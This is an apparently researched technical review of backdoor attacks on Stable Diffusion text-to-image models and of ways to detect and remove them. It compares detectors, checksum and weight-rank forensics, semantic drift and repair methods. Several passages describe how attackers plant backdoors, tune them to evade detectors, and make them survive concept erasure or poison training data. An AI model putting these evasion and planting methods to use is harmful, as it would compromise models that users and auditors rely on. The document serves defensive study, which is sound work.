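The table gives AUROC percentages on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns of results are from Zhai's NaviT2I paper, and the last two are from the later test in *Backdoor Sentinel*.

| What changes | Attack and target | T2IShield, basic | UFID | NaviT2I | NaviT2I, retest | TNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, 123 million weights | Rickrolling, whole scene | 95.4 | 72.9 | 99.9 | | |
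| Text encoder, 123 million weights | Rickrolling, style | 50.3 | 69.1 | 99.8 | | |
| Adapter on the denoiser | VillanDiffusion, whole image | 84.8 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Whole denoiser, 860 million weights | BadT2I, patch | 51.2 | 47.6 | 97.0 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| Whole denoiser, 860 million weights | DreamBooth, object | | | | 65.8 | 81.3 |
| Edited projections, 19.2 million weights | EvilEdit, object | 51.2 | 42.7 | 85.5 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
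| One personalized token, 768 numbers | Textual Inversion, object | 63.0 | 64.0 | 99.8 | | |

How well the older detectors work depends more on the backdoor's target than on the module that was trained. T2IShield's basic statistic detected Rickrolling when the target replaced the whole scene, but was no better than guessing when the target changed only the style, even though both versions train the same encoder. The two versions also used different triggers, so the target may not explain the whole gap. But VillanDiffusion and BadT2I show the same pattern. VillanDiffusion, which trains a small adapter, was easier to detect than BadT2I, which trains the full denoiser, probably because VillanDiffusion's target was a whole image and BadT2I's was a patch.

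According to Zhai, both older detectors rely on the trigger dominating the run. A whole-scene backdoor overrides the user's other words, so the attention maps become alike and changing the prompt has little effect on the output. A backdoor that adds a patch or swaps one object leaves most of the request working normally, which gives these detectors less to detect.

NaviT2I's results are the clearest evidence that attacks that change more weights are not always easier to detect. It detected the new token almost perfectly but did badly on DreamBooth, which changes about a million times as many weights. The two results come from separate tests and differ by 34 points. For attacks included in both tests, NaviT2I's results differed by at most 11 points between the tests.

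NaviT2I examines only the first denoising step. *Backdoor Sentinel* suggests that it misses the DreamBooth attack because the attack's disturbances become clear only in the middle or later steps. TNC examines more of the steps and detected this attack better, though still much less well than it detected BadT2I.

EvilEdit is difficult for every detector tested on it here, with the best AUROC between 80% and 86%. A likely reason is that, once EvilEdit has redirected the trigger, the denoiser runs much as it would for an ordinary prompt requesting the target. EvilEdit's small size can't be the whole reason, since the new token is far smaller. None of these comparisons includes TWIST, which redirects a word inside the text encoder.

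Which layers a detector uses can matter as much as the size of the change. When Zhai calculated NaviT2I's score from only the shrinking half of the U-Net, the AUROC for one-token BadT2I fell from 97.0% to 75.9%, while the result for EvilEdit improved slightly. This would be a serious problem with BadBlocks. If only the final block has changed, the earlier layers behave exactly as in a clean model during the first step, so they can't reveal the backdoor. TNC might suit this attack better because it reads the denoiser's final output, but *Backdoor Sentinel*'s main comparison doesn't include BadBlocks.

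Conversely, TNC could miss attacks on the encoder. If an altered encoder imitated the target's embeddings perfectly, the noise log would contain no sign of the backdoor. Real encoder attacks are less exact, so TNC might still detect them. But all five attacks in its main comparison change the denoiser, and good results there don't show that it can detect altered encoders.

Small changes are therefore harder to detect only when the detector averages over many unaffected layers, reads the wrong layers, or looks at the wrong steps. BadBlocks is the only one of these attacks with a direct comparison between freezing most of the denoiser and training it more fully with the same triggers, and that comparison used just one detector.

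### Backdoors designed to look normal

An attacker who knows the detector can try to train a backdoor that leaves a weaker signal. The detectors' designers tested this, and in each case hiding the backdoor had a price:

- Against Dynamic Attention Analysis, a modified EvilEdit lowered DAA-S's AUROC from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack's own success rate fell from 80% to 56%.
- Against NaviT2I, Zhai added a penalty to BadT2I's training for unusual activations. A penalty strong enough to lower the AUROC to 81.2% reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 42%, and 13% of clean prompts then set off the backdoor.
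- Against TNC, a penalty for differences between neighbouring noise estimates weakened detection but also made pictures noticeably worse, with or without the trigger.

These tests show that simple attempts at concealment can damage a backdoor, but a determined attacker might still succeed. Each detector's designers also chose the attack it was tested against, so the results need the same caution as Wu and colleagues' test of their own attack.

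IBA (Invisible Backdoor Attack) is a more serious attempt, by the same researchers as T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis. It changes the text encoder, uses sentence structure as the trigger and includes a training term that makes triggered prompts look more normal. In the test of Dynamic Attention Analysis, T2IShield's basic statistic still had an AUROC of 94.1% on IBA, but its F1 score was only 0.71%. Triggered prompts still differed from clean ones, but IBA had shifted them so that a threshold chosen for older attacks rarely caught them.

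Li and colleagues also found that older detectors became much less reliable on IBA, and they report especially large gains for SET on attacks of this kind. SET derives its boundary from clean prompts run through the suspect model rather than reusing a threshold tuned on another attack. Zhai had less success building such a backdoor. With a biblical writing style as the trigger, BadT2I succeeded only 28.5% of the time and also affected 16.3% of clean prompts. Zhai suspected that the U-Net might not capture such features well, but SemBD has since shown that the meaning of a whole sentence can serve as a trigger.

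An ordinary change in settings can also make a detector fail. TNC became much less accurate when the auditor had measured clean prompts at one guidance scale and the user chose another, because the scale changes the size of the noise estimates. Keeping a separate baseline for each guidance scale restored its accuracy.

### False alarms

Most of these tests use equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. In practice, triggers will probably be rare, so even a modest false alarm rate can make a detector hard to use.

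NaviT2I flags a prompt when its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed this threshold. The test results suggest a higher rate. On Rickrolling with a whole-scene target, the AUROC was 99.9% but the accuracy was only 91.2%. Because the scores separate clean and triggered prompts so well and the threshold is so low, nearly all the errors must be false alarms, affecting about 17.6% of clean prompts.

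If one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector with this false alarm rate would flag about 176,000 clean prompts and at most 100 triggered ones in every million. The best threshold also depends on the attack. Raising it to 1.5 standard deviations improved accuracy on this attack to 93.5% but reduced accuracy on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%.

A service that refused every flagged prompt would therefore turn away many honest users. It could instead use the alarms to decide what to investigate. NaviT2I also identifies the highest-scoring word. If the same word keeps causing alarms in otherwise different prompts, that is a better reason to suspect the model than any single alarm.

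## Finding and removing a backdoor in the model's files

Someone who has a model's files can check for a backdoor without waiting for a trigger to appear in a prompt, by comparing each file with a trusted copy of the same module. If the two should be identical, any difference exposes tampering. This works well for a text encoder that the model's makers adopted unchanged, but badly for a fine-tuned denoiser or an adapter, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original.

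### Comparing a file with a clean copy

A checksum is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same checksum. The defender computes the suspect file's checksum and compares it with that of a clean reference copy. This takes seconds and doesn't require running the model.

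The checksum test works no matter how many weights an attack changes. Rickrolling changes all the weights of the text encoder and TWIST changes 1.9% of them, but both change the checksum.

The reference checksum has to come from somewhere other than the suspect download, since an attacker can post a matching checksum next to an altered file. A mismatch can be harmless, because the checksum also changes when someone stores 32-bit weights in 16 bits or packs several modules into one file. In that case, the defender can convert the clean copy to the same format and compare the two number by number. Unaltered weights should match exactly, because the same rounding gives the same results.

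How much a mismatch proves depends on the module:

| Module | What to compare it with | What a mismatch means | Simplest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, supposedly standard | The original release | Somebody changed it | Swap in the original |
| Token dictionary and token vectors | The original release | Somebody added or changed an entry | Delete or restore the entry |
| Denoiser, supposedly unmodified | The original release | Somebody changed it | Swap in the original |
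| Denoiser, fine-tuned | The model it started from | Nothing by itself | Return to the starting model and lose the fine-tuning |
| Adapter | No earlier version exists | | Stop using the adapter |

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the easiest module to check, because the developers kept it fixed while they trained the denoiser. A fine-tuned version of the model may therefore still contain OpenAI's original encoder. If it doesn't, the owner has reason to investigate but no proof of an attack, because some people also train the encoder when they teach a model a new subject. Struppek and colleagues even used the same training that plants a backdoor to remove a concept from an encoder.

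A defender can therefore undo Rickrolling, one of the least compute-intensive and most reliable attacks, by replacing one file. An altered denoiser fails the check at once if the attacker presents it as an exact copy of the official release, but it is harder to expose if the attacker presents the model as a new style, because everyone expects the weights to differ. For adapters, even a perfect check of each file can miss a backdoor that appears only when a user loads two of them together.

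### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to *Malware Scanning* in its 2026 documentation. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the site warns users and advises the owner to remove it. A file without a result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

The site also uses scanners from outside companies. JFrog's scanner searches model files for malicious code, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. A pickle file, a common format for saving Python data, can run code when someone opens it, and the Keras software has a type of layer with a similar weakness. Some harmless model files contain code too, so JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds before reporting it as malicious. Hugging Face's page on Protect AI, also titled *Third-party scanner*, describes Guardian, a product that covers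 pickle, Keras and other exploits.

These scanners protect the user's computer from hidden programs. A backdoor in the weights changes only their values and adds no program, so a backdoored text encoder can pass all of these scans. Storing weights in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors, doesn't help against such backdoors either.

*REDEditing* points out that a direct edit is hard to notice because it leaves the model's structure and number of weights unchanged. As a temporary measure, it suggests detecting tampering with a watermark, a hidden pattern that the original maker puts in the weights and can later check. This could help someone who has no clean copy, but it needs the maker's cooperation, and ordinary fine-tuning might damage the pattern too.

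### How far the weights have moved

When a mismatch alone proves nothing, the defender can examine what changed. The simplest measure is the average distance from the clean weights, which Wu and colleagues calculated for BadBlocks as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|W^{(i)}_{\text{clean}}-W^{(i)}_{\text{backdoor}}\big| ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. The average was much smaller than for an attack that trained the whole U-Net. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that BadBlocks is hard to detect, and suggest that it would also better resist defences that clip unusual weights.

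A small average distance between the clean and backdoored weights is weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden. Suppose that both attacks move every weight they train by 0.001. The average is then 0.001 for the attack on the whole denoiser, but only 0.000021 for BadBlocks, because it trains just 2.1% of those weights. Each trained weight has still moved just as far. If Wu and colleagues averaged over the whole denoiser, freezing the other weights could by itself explain most of their result.

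Freezing most of the denoiser also leaves a pattern that averaging the changes over all its weights would hide. In a model altered by BadBlocks, nearly 98% of the denoiser's weights match the clean copy exactly, and all the changes are in a few blocks at one end. A defender can therefore focus on those blocks, whereas training the whole denoiser changes weights everywhere. People also train selected blocks for legitimate reasons, so the pattern can justify a closer look but can't prove there is a backdoor.

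### The trace of a direct edit

EvilEdit leaves a more distinctive trace. When it edits one trigger embedding, the difference between the new and old matrices has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same vector. A defender with a clean copy can subtract the two matrices and compute the singular values of the difference, which measure its size along each independent direction. One value would be large and the rest close to zero, whereas ordinary training of the whole matrix can spread the change over several hundred directions.

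The formula for EvilEdit implies a second trace. The vector that the rows share depends only on the prompt embeddings and the edit's settings, so it should be the same in all 32 edited matrices. If the edit includes no terms for protected words, this vector is a multiple of the trigger's embedding. A defender could perhaps recover the trigger by comparing the vector with the embeddings of many common words and phrases. This follows from the mathematics, not from an experiment, and later fine-tuning could obscure both traces.

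Direct edits made with REDEditing and SemBD can have a rank above one, because each method redirects many embeddings at once. A low rank can also have an innocent explanation, such as a user merging an ordinary adapter into the weights. UCE, which removes unwanted concepts, calculates its new cross-attention matrices with the same kind of formula as EvilEdit. The rank can therefore help show how somebody changed the model, but it can't show the purpose of the change.

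### STEDiff's detector

STEDF, the detector in *STEDiff*, looks for an abnormal build-up of changes in certain weights and for unevenness between denoising steps. Pan and colleagues report a best-case detection rate of 99.8%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many clean models STEDF would wrongly flag.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later compared STEDF with their own detector in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. They tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each of five attacks. STEDF's accuracy was 99.3% on BadT2I, 98.0% on EvilEdit, 97.5% on MasqLoRA and 96.2% on Rickrolling. It was lowest, at 89.3%, on STEBA, the attack that Pan and colleagues designed alongside STEDF.

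Li and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to tell malicious models from benign ones, but they tested it on sorting prompts. If both sets of prompts ran on the same backdoored model, the weights were identical for every prompt and couldn't have helped separate them. The results would then reflect only how the model behaved from step to step, and would be no evidence that STEDF can recognise a backdoored file.

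Older detectors also score unusually high in this test. NaviT2I has an AUROC of 95.5% on EvilEdit here, but only 69.7% in *Backdoor Sentinel*, for the same attack on the same version of the model. Li and colleagues may have used a backdoor that was easier to detect, so STEDF's scores may also be too high.

STEDF's usefulness also depends on which clean models it needs for comparison. Weights can look abnormal only when compared with the same model before the attack or with other models known to be clean, and the test by Li and colleagues doesn't show which comparison STEDF needs. A detector that needs the original is of little use for a fine-tuned model of unknown origin. One that learns from other clean models must be trained on enough kinds of harmless fine-tuning to avoid flagging them.

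### Damage to prompts without a trigger

A defender can also detect a backdoored text encoder with clean prompts, if they know which ones to try. Chen and Zhu used Rickrolling to link a trigger to the style "black and white photo" in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they asked the altered model for "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, it drew the cat in colour, because the attack had damaged its ability to produce the target style.

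To measure this damage, they gave the same prompt $x$ to the clean and the backdoored encoder and calculated the semantic drift score

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big),$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the two embeddings. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart. None of the prompts in the main comparison contained the trigger. For each style, 120 related prompts combined 20 subjects with six descriptions, such as "grayscale photo" or "monochrome photo". Another 120 prompts used the same subjects with neutral words such as "photo" or "image". For an attack whose target was a dog, the related prompts named puppies and various breeds.

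| Target of the backdoor | Average drift of related prompts, divided by that of unrelated prompts |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 |
| Blurry style | 3.17 |
| Dog | 1.50 |

A few related prompts drifted much further than the rest, which raised the averages, but the black-and-white prompts also drifted more as a group. The ratios don't measure how bad the images became, because even a ninefold difference could be harmless if both scores were tiny. Chen and Zhu therefore generated images with both models from the same starting noise and used an untouched CLIP model to measure how well the images fitted the prompts.

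For the black-and-white backdoor, the fit fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, on some related prompts but hardly changed on unrelated ones. The difference between the two groups of prompts was statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

The dog backdoor caused no significant difference ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu still see damage among the worst-affected dog prompts, where the loss at the 5% mark was 0.0261, against 0.0229 for unrelated prompts. But at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts did slightly worse, and 5% of 120 prompts is only six. The evidence that backdoors harm clean prompts is therefore good for styles but weak for objects.

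### Why average scores miss it

Studies of backdoors usually test clean performance on general captions, very few of which ask for a black-and-white photograph. Suppose one caption in 100 does, and the score for those captions falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The overall average then falls only from 0.300 to 0.299. Most researchers would call that no change, although the model has become much worse at one kind of request. FID probably wouldn't detect this decline either, because a colour photograph of a cat still looks like a photograph.

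The training has a similar blind spot. The ordinary captions in Rickrolling's utility loss give it little reason to protect a rare style, while the backdoor loss pulls many different triggered prompts towards that style. Chen and Zhu describe the result with an approximation for prompts close to the target $x_0$:

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\,\delta .$$

Here the drift $\Delta f$ is the difference between the backdoored and the clean embedding, $\delta$ is a small change in the prompt's embedding, and the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes around the target. Even if the target's own embedding barely moves, a large $J$ means that similar prompts drift a lot. In the paper's measurements, the drift changed faster around the target style than around unrelated prompts, and more of this change lay along just two directions.

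Changing less of the encoder can avoid the problem. Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white backdoor with Textual Inversion, which adds one token and leaves the existing weights unchanged. Images then matched both related and unrelated prompts about as well as before. They mention a few prompts that did worse. If those prompts didn't contain the new token, changed embeddings can't be the cause, so the losses may come from small differences between runs.

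Nightshade, an attack that poisons training data, also worsened the model's output for prompts close to its target. Chen and Zhu used 100 mislabelled pet pictures to make dog prompts produce cats, and the images generated from ordinary cat prompts then matched those prompts less well. They found a similar pattern of drift in an attack on an image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to Rickrolling.

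The drift score could help a defender whose text encoder has been fine-tuned for a legitimate reason, since a checksum can't distinguish that change from a backdoor. The defender could run thousands of prompts through the old and new encoders, without generating any images, and list the words whose embeddings drifted most. A cluster of words around a style unrelated to the fine-tuning would be suspicious. Chen and Zhu didn't test the score this way, so its false alarm rate on harmless fine-tuning is unknown.

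### What each repair needs

Once a defender suspects a backdoor, the choice of repair depends on what they already know:

| Repair | Must know the altered module | Must know the trigger | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a module or removing an adapter | Yes | No | A clean copy, unless it is an adapter |
| T2IShield's concept editing | No | Yes | |
| *Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair | No | No | A prompt that contains the trigger, and a reference model |
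| Erasing the target concept | No | No | Knowledge of the target |

Replacing the altered module is the most complete of these repairs. A clean text encoder has neither the backdoor nor the drift, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. If an attack needs two altered modules, as Jiang and colleagues' does, replacing one of them may stop it. A defender who isn't sure which module was altered can replace every standard module except those with fine-tuning they want to keep.

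Replacing an altered module with the original also discards anything useful the module has learned. For a fine-tuned denoiser, that could be a new style or subject, which may have taken weeks of work. An owner who wants to keep it needs a repair that removes only the backdoor. More training on clean pictures isn't dependable, since BadT2I's patch survived 10,000 steps of it.

### Editing the trigger out

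T2IShield, by Wang and colleagues, searches a flagged prompt for the trigger and then treats the trigger as a concept to remove. It uses an existing editing method to make the model respond to the trigger as it would to an empty text. Such methods include ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, and UCE, which edits the key and value matrices in the denoiser.

Removing the backdoor depends on identifying the trigger. Li and colleagues tested how often three methods identified every word or character of it. T2IShield did so for 86.8% of prompts when the trigger was a single token and 73.8% when it was a sentence. The rates for NaviT2I were 96.8% and 81.5%. Li and colleagues' own method, which replaces each word in turn with words that carry little meaning and checks how much less abnormal the run becomes, reached 98.8% and 89.2%. An owner needs to find the trigger only once, so even the lowest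 of these rates may be enough if several triggered prompts are available.

Concept editing also leaves the drift in place. Chen and Zhu point out that concept editing changes how the model handles the trigger, whereas the drift affects prompts that never contained the trigger. The black-and-white cat could therefore still come out in colour after the trigger stops working. They suggest training the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. That makes sense if the encoder contains changes worth keeping, but otherwise installing the clean encoder is simpler.

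If a trigger is made of ordinary words, the defender also has to restore their normal meaning. When "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, making the phrase behave like an empty text removes the zebra but doesn't make the model produce a dog again.

### Repairing the model without finding the trigger

*Backdoor Sentinel* avoids this problem by showing the model the images it should have generated. The repair starts from one prompt flagged by a detector. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep all the original wording, so the trigger stays in even though nobody knows which words form it. A second image model, the reference, generates the correct image for each version, and the suspect model generates its own.

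The repair then trains the suspect model to minimise

$$\big\lVert\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\cos\big(\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\,\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{poison},t},t,c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is a prompt containing the trigger, $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ are noisy versions of the correct picture and the suspect model's picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the correct picture, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise. The first term teaches the model to draw the correct picture despite the trigger. The second pushes its estimates for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the denoising that leads to the attacker's target. Training covers only the range of denoising steps where the detector found the disturbance, and takes about three minutes on one A100 GPU.

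The comparison with concept editing used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first four result columns show the attack success rate after each repair, and the last shows the average FID on clean prompts.

| Repair | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 92.9% | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 81.7% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91.4% | 90.2 |
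| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 42.4 |

ReFACT worked well only on the one-token trigger. UCE stopped three of the four backdoors but badly degraded clean images, especially for the one-token trigger, where FID rose from 39.3 to 128.5. The new repair nearly eliminated all four backdoors.

Limiting the training to certain steps helped. With the same amount of training spread over all steps, the sentence trigger still worked 41.8% of the time. Four times as much training reduced this to 0.3%, but FID on clean prompts was 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the limited version.

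The repair made clean images worse in three of the four cases, raising FID by 11% to 22%. The average FID stayed level only because the DreamBooth model's FID improved from 54.8 to 35.1. The DreamBooth attack had badly damaged clean images, so pulling the model towards a clean one repaired some of the damage.

The choice of reference also favoured the repair. The researchers repaired altered copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 using pictures from a clean copy of the same version, then used FID to measure how closely the repaired copies' pictures resembled the clean copy's. This test can't show whether the repair preserves a fine-tuned model's distinctive style. In a separate test, the researchers repaired SDXL with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, so the reference doesn't have to be the same model.

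All four backdoors in the comparison were in the denoiser, so the results don't show how well the method repairs an altered text encoder. Training on versions of one prompt probably wouldn't undo drift around a whole style. The repair also needs a triggered prompt, so it can't begin until somebody has used the trigger and a detector has caught that prompt.

### Erasing the target instead

A defender who does not know the trigger or which module contains the backdoor may still know what the model must never generate. Concept erasure methods change a model so that it no longer produces a named person, object or type of content. If the erasure were complete, a backdoor could no longer make the model produce that content.

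Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this works when a backdoor is already in the model. They linked a meaningless trigger to a concept, had an erasure method remove the concept, and then used the trigger to ask for it. The backdoors entered the model in four ways:

- **Training data.** Mislabelled pictures made up 1% of the data used for fine-tuning.
- **Text encoder.** An adapted version of Rickrolling changed only the encoder.
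- **Cross-attention.** An adapted version of EvilEdit changed the key and value matrices.
- **Whole denoiser.** Low-rank adapters in all the U-Net's layers taught it to treat the trigger as the concept. The training also kept its noise estimates for other concepts and for the empty prompt close to those of the original.

Braun and colleagues tested six erasure methods, three of which search for other ways to reach the erased concept. Backdoors in the text encoder and the cross-attention matrices had modest success against some of these methods, but those spread through the whole denoiser survived much better. When the target was an object, the trigger still produced it 71.6% of the time on average and up to 94.4%. For celebrities, the highest success rate of any backdoor was 82.5%.

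A likely reason is that an encoder backdoor reaches its target through the concept's own embedding. Once erasure has trained the denoiser not to draw a ship from the embedding for "ship", a trigger that produces a similar embedding fails too. A backdoor trained into the denoiser can link the trigger to the picture without relying on that embedding, so erasure may leave it intact.

The deepest attack in this experiment was the most persistent, even though it trained only low-rank adapters. A backdoor with few trained weights can therefore be harder to remove than one that changes the whole text encoder. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor's location, because the deepest attack also had a different training objective from the two shallower ones.

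An attacker with no access to the model could also plant a backdoor by poisoning its training data. The trigger then brought back erased celebrities up to 80.2% of the time and erased objects up to 92.7%. Comparing a downloaded model's files with the official release before erasing concepts would expose the three attacks that change weights directly. It wouldn't expose poisoned data if the official developers had trained on it, because the official release would contain the same backdoor.
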